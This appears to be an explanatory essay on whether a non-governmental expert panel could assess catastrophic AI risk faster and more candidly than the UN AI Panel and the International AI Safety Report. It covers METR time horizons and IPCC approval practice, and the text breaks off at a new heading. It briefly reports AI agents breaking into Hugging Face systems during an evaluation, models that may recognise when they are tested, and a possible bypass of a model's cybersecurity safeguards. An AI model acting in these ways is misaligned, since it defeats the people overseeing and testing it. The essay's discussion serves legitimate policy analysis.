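# Non-governmental expert panels and the assessment of advanced AI risk

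## What is a non-governmental assessment panel, and who assesses advanced AI today?

An assessment panel is a group of experts who judge what the existing evidence on a question shows and report their judgement in writing to decision-makers. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which was founded in 1988 and has governments as its members. Scientists have also set up panels without being asked by any government, on subjects including the ingredients of nuclear weapons, chemical pollution, social progress and online information. A panel counts as non-governmental if no government commissions it, appoints its experts or approves its text, regardless of who funds it.

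Governments have created two bodies that assess advanced AI. The International AI Safety Report is a review of the risks of general-purpose AI that the UK government commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) consists of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Both cover catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. No academic or civil-society panel does quite the same job for AI. Whether one could do it faster and more candidly depends partly on how much governments control the existing bodies, which is less than one might expect.

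### What counts as an assessment

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that plan and act on their own towards a goal) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. That September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced a brief on the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its members considered the incident alongside wider research on agents whose goals depart from their instructions. They concluded that stopping this one incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

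That is an assessment. Original research would have produced new evidence, for example by running the same agents again under different conditions. A product test would have checked whether one model is safe enough to release. An advocacy group would have started from a measure it wanted, such as a licensing law, and argued for it.

In practice, assessment and original research overlap. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2022* estimated that the world held about 1,335 tons of highly enriched uranium in 2021, give or take 125 tons. That estimate required original calculation, but the report still counts as assessment because the experts judged scattered evidence and stated how uncertain they were.

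With AI, assessors also have to judge the product tests themselves, because policymakers can't tell from a score alone who designed the test or whether the model recognised it as one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) pointed out in its preliminary report that July that frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems, and that some models may recognise when they are being tested.

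Assessment is harder to separate from advocacy, and non-governmental panels have often not tried very hard to keep them separate. The fissile materials panel describes its mission as analysing the technical basis for policies that would secure and reduce weapon-usable stockpiles, so it starts with a policy goal. The two official AI bodies work under a stricter rule. The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, and the UN Panel must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". A non-governmental panel could adopt the same rule. If it doesn't, it is free to say what should happen next, but it gives opponents an easy reason to dismiss its findings.

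The UN has also long kept assessment separate from rule-making. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, trace this practice to the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, which the General Assembly set up in 1955. The committee evaluates radiation sources and people's exposure to them, and leaves safety standards to bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Velasco and colleagues credit this separation with preserving the committee's neutrality. That seems plausible, though governments also have less reason to fight over a committee that cannot set standards.

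### Four questions that sort the panels

Panels with nearly identical names can answer to very different people, so it is more useful to compare them by who commissions the work, who appoints the authors, who pays, and who approves the text.

The members of an intergovernmental panel are states, which approve its procedures and summaries. In the IPCC, the standard example, governments nominate the experts, and delegates later approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Governments also create government-mandated panels, but the experts control the text. Both AI bodies are of this type. In a non-governmental panel, the experts or their host institutions decide everything except perhaps the funding, which may come from any source.

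| Body | Who commissions it | Who appoints the authors | Who pays | Who approves the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Its 195 member governments | Selection from experts whom governments nominate | UN agencies and voluntary contributions | Governments, for the summary for policymakers |
| UN Panel | UN General Assembly | UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Voluntary donors, mostly governments | The 40 experts |
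| International AI Safety Report | UK government, after the Bletchley summit | The Chair leads an independent writing team | UK government support, with help from a Canadian institute | The Chair and the writers |
| International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) | Its own experts | The panel | Two US foundations, through Princeton University | The panel |
| International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) | Its own organisation | The organisation | Grants and donations | The organisation |
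| International Panel on Chemical Pollution (IPCP) | Its own scientists | The network | Grants and contributions | The network |
| International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP) | Its own scholars | The initiative | Princeton University, among others | The scholars |

The four non-governmental panels in the table have little in common. IPFM, which began work in January 2006, is a group of arms-control and nonproliferation experts from 17 countries who estimate stocks of weapon-usable uranium and plutonium. According to its *About IPIE*, the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss non-profit, launched in May 2023 to assess threats such as disinformation and algorithmic manipulation. IPCP is a scientists' network that campaigned for an intergovernmental panel on chemicals. It is separate from the intergovernmental panel on chemicals, waste and pollution that the UN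 created in 2025. IPSP brought together nearly 300 researchers under the economist Amartya Sen. According to Kelly (2018) in *Can We Build a Better Society?*, they worked for three years on a three-volume report about the prospects for social progress.

### How the International AI Safety Report works

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 wanted a common evidence base on advanced AI, and the UK agreed to produce it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition of the report in February 2026.

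A team of more than 30 people writes the text, under Bengio, two lead writers and several chapter leads. Most of them work at universities, research institutes and think tanks. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The team then sends a consolidated draft to a wider set of readers and decides what to change in response to their comments. Bengio and colleagues say the writers have "full discretion" over the content. The Chair has final responsibility for it.

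More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate representatives to the report's Expert Advisory Panel, which gives only technical feedback. Some nominees have been serving officials. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Privitera and Besiroglu), the interim report of 2024, listed the UK government's chief scientific adviser and a member of the US Department of Commerce among them. The 2026 edition names China, India and the European Union as nominators, but not the United States. An official on the panel can tell the writers that a passage is wrong, but the writers can still keep it. At the IPCC, by contrast, a delegate who objects to a sentence can hold up its approval.

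Eighteen firms also reviewed the 2026 draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the frontier developers read and criticised an account of the dangers of their own products before it was published. About 30 civil-society organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Society, reviewed it too. A separate group of senior advisers includes Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned about AI takeover, and Arvind Narayanan, who is well known for doubting such forecasts. The writers don't have to agree with any of these people. The comments surely have some effect, as they are meant to, and company engineers know things about their models that outsiders don't.

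The UK's strongest influence over the process is probably administrative. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff for the 2026 edition work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the other five work at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The text is Crown copyright, and a UK minister contributed a foreword. The British government could therefore end the process or cut its resources without asking anyone to change the text, though none of this is evidence that officials shape the findings.

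The 2026 edition also narrowed its subject to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, partly to complement the UN's new panel. The remaining risks, which include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons and loss of control, are close to those a non-governmental panel on catastrophic risk would want to cover.

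### How the UN Panel works

The UN General Assembly created the UN Panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The resolution provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and nobody who works for the UN may join. Members must disclose conflicts of interest when they apply and keep the disclosure up to date. The panel must give the Assembly one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. It covers AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks, so catastrophic risk is only one of its topics, alongside health care, schooling, jobs and the world's underserved languages.

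The UN handled every stage of the selection. An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. The US representative objected to what she called the "nontransparent way" of choosing the panel and said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies open to authoritarian influence.

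The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026. They then wrote a preliminary report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report is based on what they call "broad consensus", which means that no member has to endorse every point. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. On matters of substance they answered to the panel and not to the UN, which the panel says protects its scientific independence.

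The UN's digital office coordinates the panel's secretariat. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the findings need no UN review or approval. Unlike the IPCC, the panel has no plenary of governments to set its rules. Oweke, who represented the developing countries' bloc in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the resolution contains little on procedure because governments could not agree on more. Developing countries had wanted a way for governments to give the panel some guidance, as well as a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any such guidance. The members therefore have to write their own working rules, which Oweke thinks will be hard for 40 people who meet mostly online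 and most of whom do not know the UN.

### A difference of degree

These two bodies already handle approval of their text as a non-governmental panel would, and who approves the text matters most for what readers see. Choosing between these bodies and such a panel is therefore not a simple choice between government science and independent science.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise that claim in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They complain that the panel has published no individual declarations of interest and no account of how it settles disagreements. They also say it is unclear whether states can filter its outputs as they filter the IPCC's summaries. The FAQ answers this last point directly, at least on paper. The complaint about declarations is stronger. In a press release, the Independent International Scientific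 Panel on AI (2026) described its members as independent of any company, while Oweke counts four of the 40 whose main job is at a large US technology firm. Both can be true, since members serve in a personal capacity, but without published declarations an outsider has little to check them against.

Governments still set the terms under which these panels work. The Assembly confined the UN Panel to non-military AI, so the members left out autonomous weapons and those chemical and biological risks that fall in the military domain. This is a serious gap for a body concerned with catastrophic risk, and the members' freedom over wording cannot fill it. The Assembly also chose the members, and it can reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027, when it reviews the wider UN agreement on digital technology from which the panel grew. The British government has comparable power over the Safety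 Report through its support for the secretariat.

A non-governmental panel would avoid these controls but would depend on its hosts and funders. IPFM relies on Princeton University for administration and research support, and IPSP also had Princeton's backing. A foundation that declines to renew a grant can close a panel about as effectively as a ministry can. Comparing the two sets of dependencies would help show how much more freedom a non-governmental panel would have than bodies whose experts already control their own text.

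The two official bodies also share some of the same people. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and two members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. If both bodies reach the same conclusion about loss of control, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A panel with different leadership would add a more independent assessment, even if it were no faster or blunter.

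### The groups that already measure and grade AI

Much of the evidence in the official assessments comes from outside government. METR, a research non-profit, tests what AI models can do on their own. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation of whether OpenAI's GPT-5, or models soon to follow it, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR also measures the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long those tasks take skilled people. The UN Panel's preliminary report uses the resulting trend, a doubling every four to seven months, to argue that agents will soon handle work that takes a programmer days or weeks.

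Epoch AI, a research group, collects data on models, computing power and test scores. The UN Panel adapted its main chart of AI progress from Epoch's figures. These include a rise from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch runs. Epoch researcher Anson Ho belongs to the writing group of the 2026 Safety Report, and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu helped to write the 2024 interim report. The 2026 Safety Report also used work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies expert predictions, for its scenarios of where AI may be by 2030. The UN Panel took its count of notable models in 2025 (59 from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else) from Stanford University's AI Index.

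The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. It also publishes an AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade the leading developers on their safety practices. The grades are easy to understand and quote, but they measure a company's conduct rather than the likelihood of a catastrophe.

None of these groups is an assessment panel in the full sense. METR comes closest, because its risk assessments weigh several kinds of evidence, but it assesses one developer or one model at a time. These groups have shown that people outside government can produce measurements good enough for official bodies to build on. Tucker and colleagues see a weakness in this, arguing that the UN Panel warns against developers testing their own products but bases its claims about capabilities on evidence from developers or groups close to them. The task-doubling figure is one of their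 examples. A non-governmental panel would draw on the same small pool of evidence and face the same objection.

### Six tests

A case for a non-governmental panel on AI risk must be sound on six points, and the panels that scientists have set up in other fields provide evidence on each.

- Speed is the time that passes between an event, or a new body of evidence, and a published judgement about it.
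- Candour is the plainness with which a panel states findings that governments, companies or its own backers would prefer not to hear, including disagreement among its members.
- Funder influence is any effect that the source of the money has on the questions a panel asks, the experts it picks or the conclusions it reaches.
- Access to secret information is a panel's ability to see what companies and governments hold back, or to work it out reliably from what they release.
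- Policy uptake is the traceable use of a panel's findings in a law, treaty, institution or official decision.
- Durability is a panel's capacity to go on publishing after its first report, its founders and its first grant have gone.

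## Would a non-governmental panel report faster?

The dates only partly support the expectation that a non-governmental panel would publish sooner. Experts who set up their own panel can save a lot of set-up time because they don't have to wait for governments to agree on its mandate and members. They save less time on writing. Some of the evidence in a report is also months old by publication day, and independence from governments doesn't make the evidence a panel takes from other people any more recent.

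### The timetables

| Body | Starting point | What it published | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Start of an assessment cycle | The cycle's full set of reports | Six to seven years |
| IPSP | 2014 | Three volumes, 2018 | About four years |
| IPIE's panel on AI audits | Newly formed in March 2024 | Summary, December 2024; full report, February 2025 | Nine months to the summary, eleven to the full report |
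| IPFM | Its previous estimate | A new estimate of stocks | About a year |
| International AI Safety Report | Mandate from the Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Interim report, May 2024; full reports, January 2025 and February 2026; shorter updates between them | Six months to the interim report, fourteen to the first full one |
| UN Panel | Agreement in principle, September 2024 | Preliminary report, 1 July 2026 | 21 months, including four after the first meeting |

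A government commissioned the report with the quickest start in the table. The UK could ask Bengio to lead the work and lend him staff without negotiating every detail with other states, and the interim report came out six months after the summit. The UN Panel took far longer because states spent eleven months settling its terms and nearly six more choosing its members, so its experts first met about 17 months into the 21-month process.

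The best argument that a non-governmental panel would report faster is that it could have skipped most of those 17 months, though it would still have had to raise money and recruit people. But IPIE's panel on AI audits, which had no government to wait for, took nine months to produce a summary on a fairly narrow subject. IPSP, which had nearly 300 authors covering the whole of social progress, took about four years. The breadth of the subject and the number of authors seem to affect speed more than who commissioned the work.

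The official AI reports also follow the diplomatic calendar. The Safety Report's interim version appeared in the same month as the Seoul summit, the first full edition just before the Paris summit, and the second just before the summit in India. Tucker and colleagues make a similar complaint about the UN Panel, whose reports feed an intergovernmental dialogue on dates the panel does not control. Such deadlines force people to finish, but an important finding in March may have to wait for the next summit unless the writers issue a short update.

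Planning also takes time. Bengio and colleagues list a planning phase from February to July 2025, nearly half the time between the two full editions. A non-governmental panel could consult fewer people about its scope and publish when the evidence changed.

### How quickly evidence on AI ages

A delay of a year hardly matters for IPFM, because a stock of uranium that took decades to build up changes little in a year, whereas AI capabilities change a lot in that time.

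If a capability doubles every *d* months, a report whose evidence is *L* months old understates the present level by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). The table gives this factor for doubling times of seven and four months, the ends of the range the UN Panel used for AI agents.

| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |
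| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 |

Those doubling times come from a measure called the "time horizon", which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times gives the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its chance of success, which falls as the tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

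P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *b* is how steeply success falls off, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has an even chance. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

So a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

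In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably" do certain programming jobs that take a person around half an hour. A year earlier, the limit had been less than ten minutes. The word "reliably" suggests something like an 80% horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts METR's highest 50% figure in mid-January at about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Both figures can be right. A manager who wants work done correctly should care about the half hour, but someone worried about an attacker who can run the same agent many times should probably care more about the five hours.

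By early December 2026 the half-hour statement was ten months old. In that time, half an hour would have grown to about 80 minutes if the capability doubled every seven months, or to nearly three hours if it doubled every four. METR finds that its 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so it is reasonable to use the same doubling time for both.

The latest measurements fit the faster rate. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. METR's top figure rose from five hours to a 40-hour week, which is three doublings, in about ten months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, and most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

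An attentive reader can update the figure in the February sentence. A rise from under ten minutes to half an hour in a year is at least 1.6 doublings, or one every seven and a half months at the slowest. Ten months later, that reader could have guessed 75 minutes or more. Any panel, official or not, could help its findings stay useful for longer by printing the date of its evidence and the rate of change beside each figure.

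Even people who work with the measurements every day have trouble keeping up with AI progress. On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by 5 March she was calling her forecast much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the jump may have been anywhere from very small to very large.

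### What the formula leaves out

The formula depends on the doubling time, not on the hours, which are less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

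Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Much of the improvement that Bengio and colleagues reported, from under ten minutes to half an hour, falls in this range. The later rise from half an hour to several hours was a bigger advance than the number of doublings suggests.

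A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than real jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. Faisal gives Naam's figures as an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Some of the gap may exist because employees gave the models impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses.

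If he is even roughly right, the February statement was too generous about everyday work inside these companies and was still too generous in the autumn, so being out of date was not its main problem on that subject. A slow panel that carefully explained what kind of work a score measures could inform readers better than a fast one that just passed on the latest score.

METR has been moving in the same direction. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports results from an updated set of tasks, some of them much longer and more open-ended. One task asked models to design evaluations that METR itself could use. METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, newer models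 such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Evidence about models' judgement therefore also goes out of date, but nobody has a good estimate of its doubling time yet.

### Measuring is faster than synthesising

METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. On 5 November 2026 it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research only the month before. Epoch AI is about as quick. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, within days of their November releases. It compared them with four other models on real tasks from Epoch's own work and found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

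No synthesis in the timetable comes close to that pace. METR and Epoch are fast because they ask narrow questions, collect the data themselves and need only a few colleagues to agree on the answer. Both are also private organisations, but independence from government doesn't explain the difference, since IPIE and IPSP are independent too. A panel that synthesises has to wait for work like METR's and Epoch's and then write its own report, so *L* includes both delays.

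Measurements can also fail in ways that a synthesis needs to explain. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) wrote that even its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved almost all of it. By May it was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Because a new result from a saturated test can mislead people more than an old result from a good test, someone has to tell policymakers which kind they are looking at.

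A panel that synthesises evidence would gain more from publishing more often than from writing faster. Suppose its evidence is three months old when a report appears, and the capability it describes doubles every four months. An annual report would understate the capability by a factor of 1.7 on publication day and about 13 just before the next edition. With quarterly reports and the same three-month lag, the factor would peak at about 2.8. A non-governmental panel could adopt a quarterly schedule without anyone's permission if it could pay permanent staff.

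But the official bodies can do something similar. The Safety Report has issued updates between its full editions. The UN Panel announced its brief on the Hugging Face breach within a few months of the incident.

### A decision that took three days

Events in the summer of 2026 were a harsh test of reporting speed. *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (Harvey, 2026) reports that on Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model of its powerful "Mythos class" available to ordinary customers. That Friday the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

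The government did not publish the order, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of Anthropic's account, officials were worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The suspension lasted 18 days, according to Tucker and colleagues, who describe both the order and its reversal as acts of executive discretion.

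An official who wanted an outside assessment that week would have found little. The February Safety Report has chapters on cyberattacks and technical safeguards, but it was four months old and came out before the models were on the market. METR had added an early version of a related model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its chart on 8 May, with the warning about figures above 16 hours. But a time horizon measures what a model can do, not how easily people can get past its safeguards, so it would not have answered the question. The UN Panel's first report came out on 1 July, about a day after the suspension ended.

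A non-governmental panel would not have produced an assessment of Fable 5 between Tuesday and Friday either. Even METR, starting on release day, would have finished between 16 and 23 June, too late for the order but in time for the decision to lift it. A group with access before the release could have finished earlier.

An already written judgement on how often people get round such safeguards, and how much that adds to what attackers can do without the model, might have helped on the Friday. The question was foreseeable in general, though not for this particular model. Any kind of panel could keep a few such judgements up to date without being especially quick.

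### What speed costs

Faster work gets less review. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published measurements. A slower process might have caught it before publication. But METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can check the work afterwards, as ErnestScribbler did. Checking after publication suits a chart better than a warning about catastrophe, because people may remember the warning long after it is withdrawn.

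Coverage suffers as well. METR says it cannot promise to test every notable model, and in the spring of 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent ones without a time horizon, so its chart was not a complete ranking. The Safety Report, by contrast, covers topics from biological weapons to labour markets, and its writers then wait for reviewers' comments. A panel on catastrophic risk could drop labour markets, but it should be reluctant to drop the outside reviewers, who need time to read.

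Regional balance is harder to fix later. The UN spent months choosing its panel's members from applicants all over the world. Organisers who recruited a panel in a few weeks would mostly call people they already knew, many of them at a handful of American and British institutions. This could easily change which dangers the panel looked at, though it would not change a time-horizon figure. The Kenyan or Brazilian government would have a fair reason to ask who had chosen the experts.

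But seeking that balance delayed the UN Panel mainly during set-up. Its 40 members produced a report within four months of first meeting, less time than IPIE's panel took to produce a summary. A non-governmental panel started in late 2024, when governments had only agreed in principle to create the UN Panel, could have reported a year or more before it. One started now would still have to raise money and recruit members, while both official bodies are already publishing.

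## Would it speak more candidly about catastrophic risk?

A non-governmental panel could be more candid than the two official AI bodies, mainly because it could publish probabilities, grade companies by name and recommend action. Freedom from government editing would matter less, since no government edits the official AI texts now. The panel's scientists might also tone down alarming findings, as climate scientists have tended to do on their own.

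Outsiders cannot see what a panel's members believed but left out, so they have to judge its candour from the published text. They can easily check for four signs: a probability for the bad outcome, the names of the companies involved, an account of where the experts disagree, and a recommendation. None of these proves that a panel is honest or right, and a panel could invent its probabilities. But a text with none of the four leaves a minister with very little to hold the experts accountable for.

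### How governments edit an IPCC summary

Governments influence an IPCC report from the start. Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025), in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, explain that member governments decide which reports to produce, elect the scientists who lead the work, nominate authors, approve the outline and comment on drafts. Line-by-line approval of the summary for policymakers comes last, and works roughly like this:

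1. The authors draft the summary from the chapters of the full report, and governments send written comments.
2. The authors revise the draft and bring it to a meeting of government delegates that usually lasts about a week.
3. The chair puts one sentence at a time on a screen, and any delegate may object or propose other words.
4. The authors check whether the proposed words still match the chapters, and can refuse a change that doesn't.
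5. If the argument drags on, a smaller group leaves the room to look for wording that everyone can accept.
6. The sentence passes when nobody objects any longer. If that never happens, it usually comes out.

Governments accept the chapters as a whole, not line by line, so a finding that delegates keep out of the document ministers read remains in the long report behind it.

In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared at least an early and a final draft of eight summaries from the 2007 and 2014 assessments, according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. Government review and approval generally made the summaries longer, by 17% to 53% across the assessments, but politically sensitive passages on which delegates could not agree became shorter.

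The researchers also went through every revision to one summary they knew well. Their conference abstract, *How IPCC Science-Policy Interactions Shape Its Policymaker Summaries* (2016), reports that most of the changes came before the delegates met. Those early changes mainly improved clarity, rigour and explanation, while changes made in the meeting had more to do with policy relevance, fuller lists of examples and nuances of expert judgement.

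This makes approval look fairly harmless, but there are two reasons for caution. Chris Field, one of the researchers, had co-chaired the group behind one of the eight summaries, and he calls the approval process "a little jewel". Word counts also don't measure how much the missing words mattered, and a summary can grow by half and still lose the figure that a minister most needed.

In 2014, government delegates removed figures from the IPCC's draft summary on mitigation (ways to reduce emissions), arguably for political reasons. The figures sorted countries by income and showed emissions growing fastest in the upper-middle group, which includes China. Some developing countries feared that climate negotiators would use the same grouping to share out emissions cuts, and the delegates could not agree on keeping the figures. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group behind the summary,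 denied that it had become a summary *by* policymakers, in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*. But he said he would have liked wider agreement, particularly on how past climate policies had worked.

A year earlier, a similar fight over another summary had ended in the authors' favour. Their draft included the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among its opponents, according to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea entered the IPCC's work. The authors had heard rumours of the opposition and prepared for it. Delegates approved the carbon budget last, according to reports from the meeting.

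The carbon budget rested on a physical relationship that the authors could defend from published research. The income groups were one of several reasonable ways to sort countries, so science could not settle the argument. An estimate of the chance that people lose control of AI would be more like the income groups, because it rests heavily on judgement. Governments would probably reject such an estimate if they had to approve it line by line.

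Approval does have a benefit. *Climate summaries 'for grownups,' but not too difficult for policymakers* (2016) quotes Mach as saying that agreeing on every sentence "builds ownership of the science" among researchers and governments. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* likewise describes ownership as a large part of the IPCC's perceived success. Governments can more easily reject a text they never agreed to, and the United States declined to back the 2026 Safety Report.

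### How scientists understate risk on their own

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Because their profession values restraint and objectivity, scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for an unsurprising one, so on average they understate the danger.

Brysse and colleagues give sea level as one example. In 2001 the IPCC projected an average rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, overestimated both warming and sea-level rise, but Brysse and colleagues find either no bias or underestimation in later reports.

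Their account of the 2007 assessment shows how this can happen without anyone lying. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing faster than the models had predicted. The assessment team could have used the models anyway with a warning, tried several rough methods, or called their figure a probable minimum. They instead assumed that the flow of ice would stay roughly constant, and said so. They projected a sea level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres.

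The authors made that choice themselves, before any delegate could object. Some later said it was the best judgement possible at the time, which may be true. But Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups writing assessments are more drawn to the less dramatic option than scientists working alone. If so, an independent panel would be drawn to it as well.

Scientists also have practical reasons to be careful. In February 1992, NASA researchers warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. Late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Conservative newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers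 of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that for many climate scenarios the scientists' best guesses were worse than what the IPCC printed.

These cases don't cleanly separate the effects of scientific habit from those of government pressure. The IPCC belongs to governments, NASA is a government agency, and an author who expects a hostile delegate may soften a sentence in advance. Some climate scientists also reject the broader claim that their field has underestimated climate change. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Alexis Berg of Harvard University wrote that projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. That is a fair answer to the claim that the whole field got warming badly wrong, but it doesn't explain the ice-sheet decision.

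Outside review can make a panel less candid, as pressure from governments can. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws partly on the experience of an IPCC lead author, suggests that authors may respond to critical comments by avoiding clear statements. Most of those comments arrive before the government delegates meet, and many come from other experts. A non-governmental panel that wanted careful review would get such comments too.

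There is some evidence of the same caution about AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a study by the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% on FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the leading score had passed both marks by mid-2026. The forecast and the score may not cover exactly the same problems, but the experts were clearly too cautious. Their underestimate makes it harder to assume that AI experts usually exaggerate, though it doesn't prove that they also underestimate the risk of catastrophe.

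### An independent assessment of nuclear war

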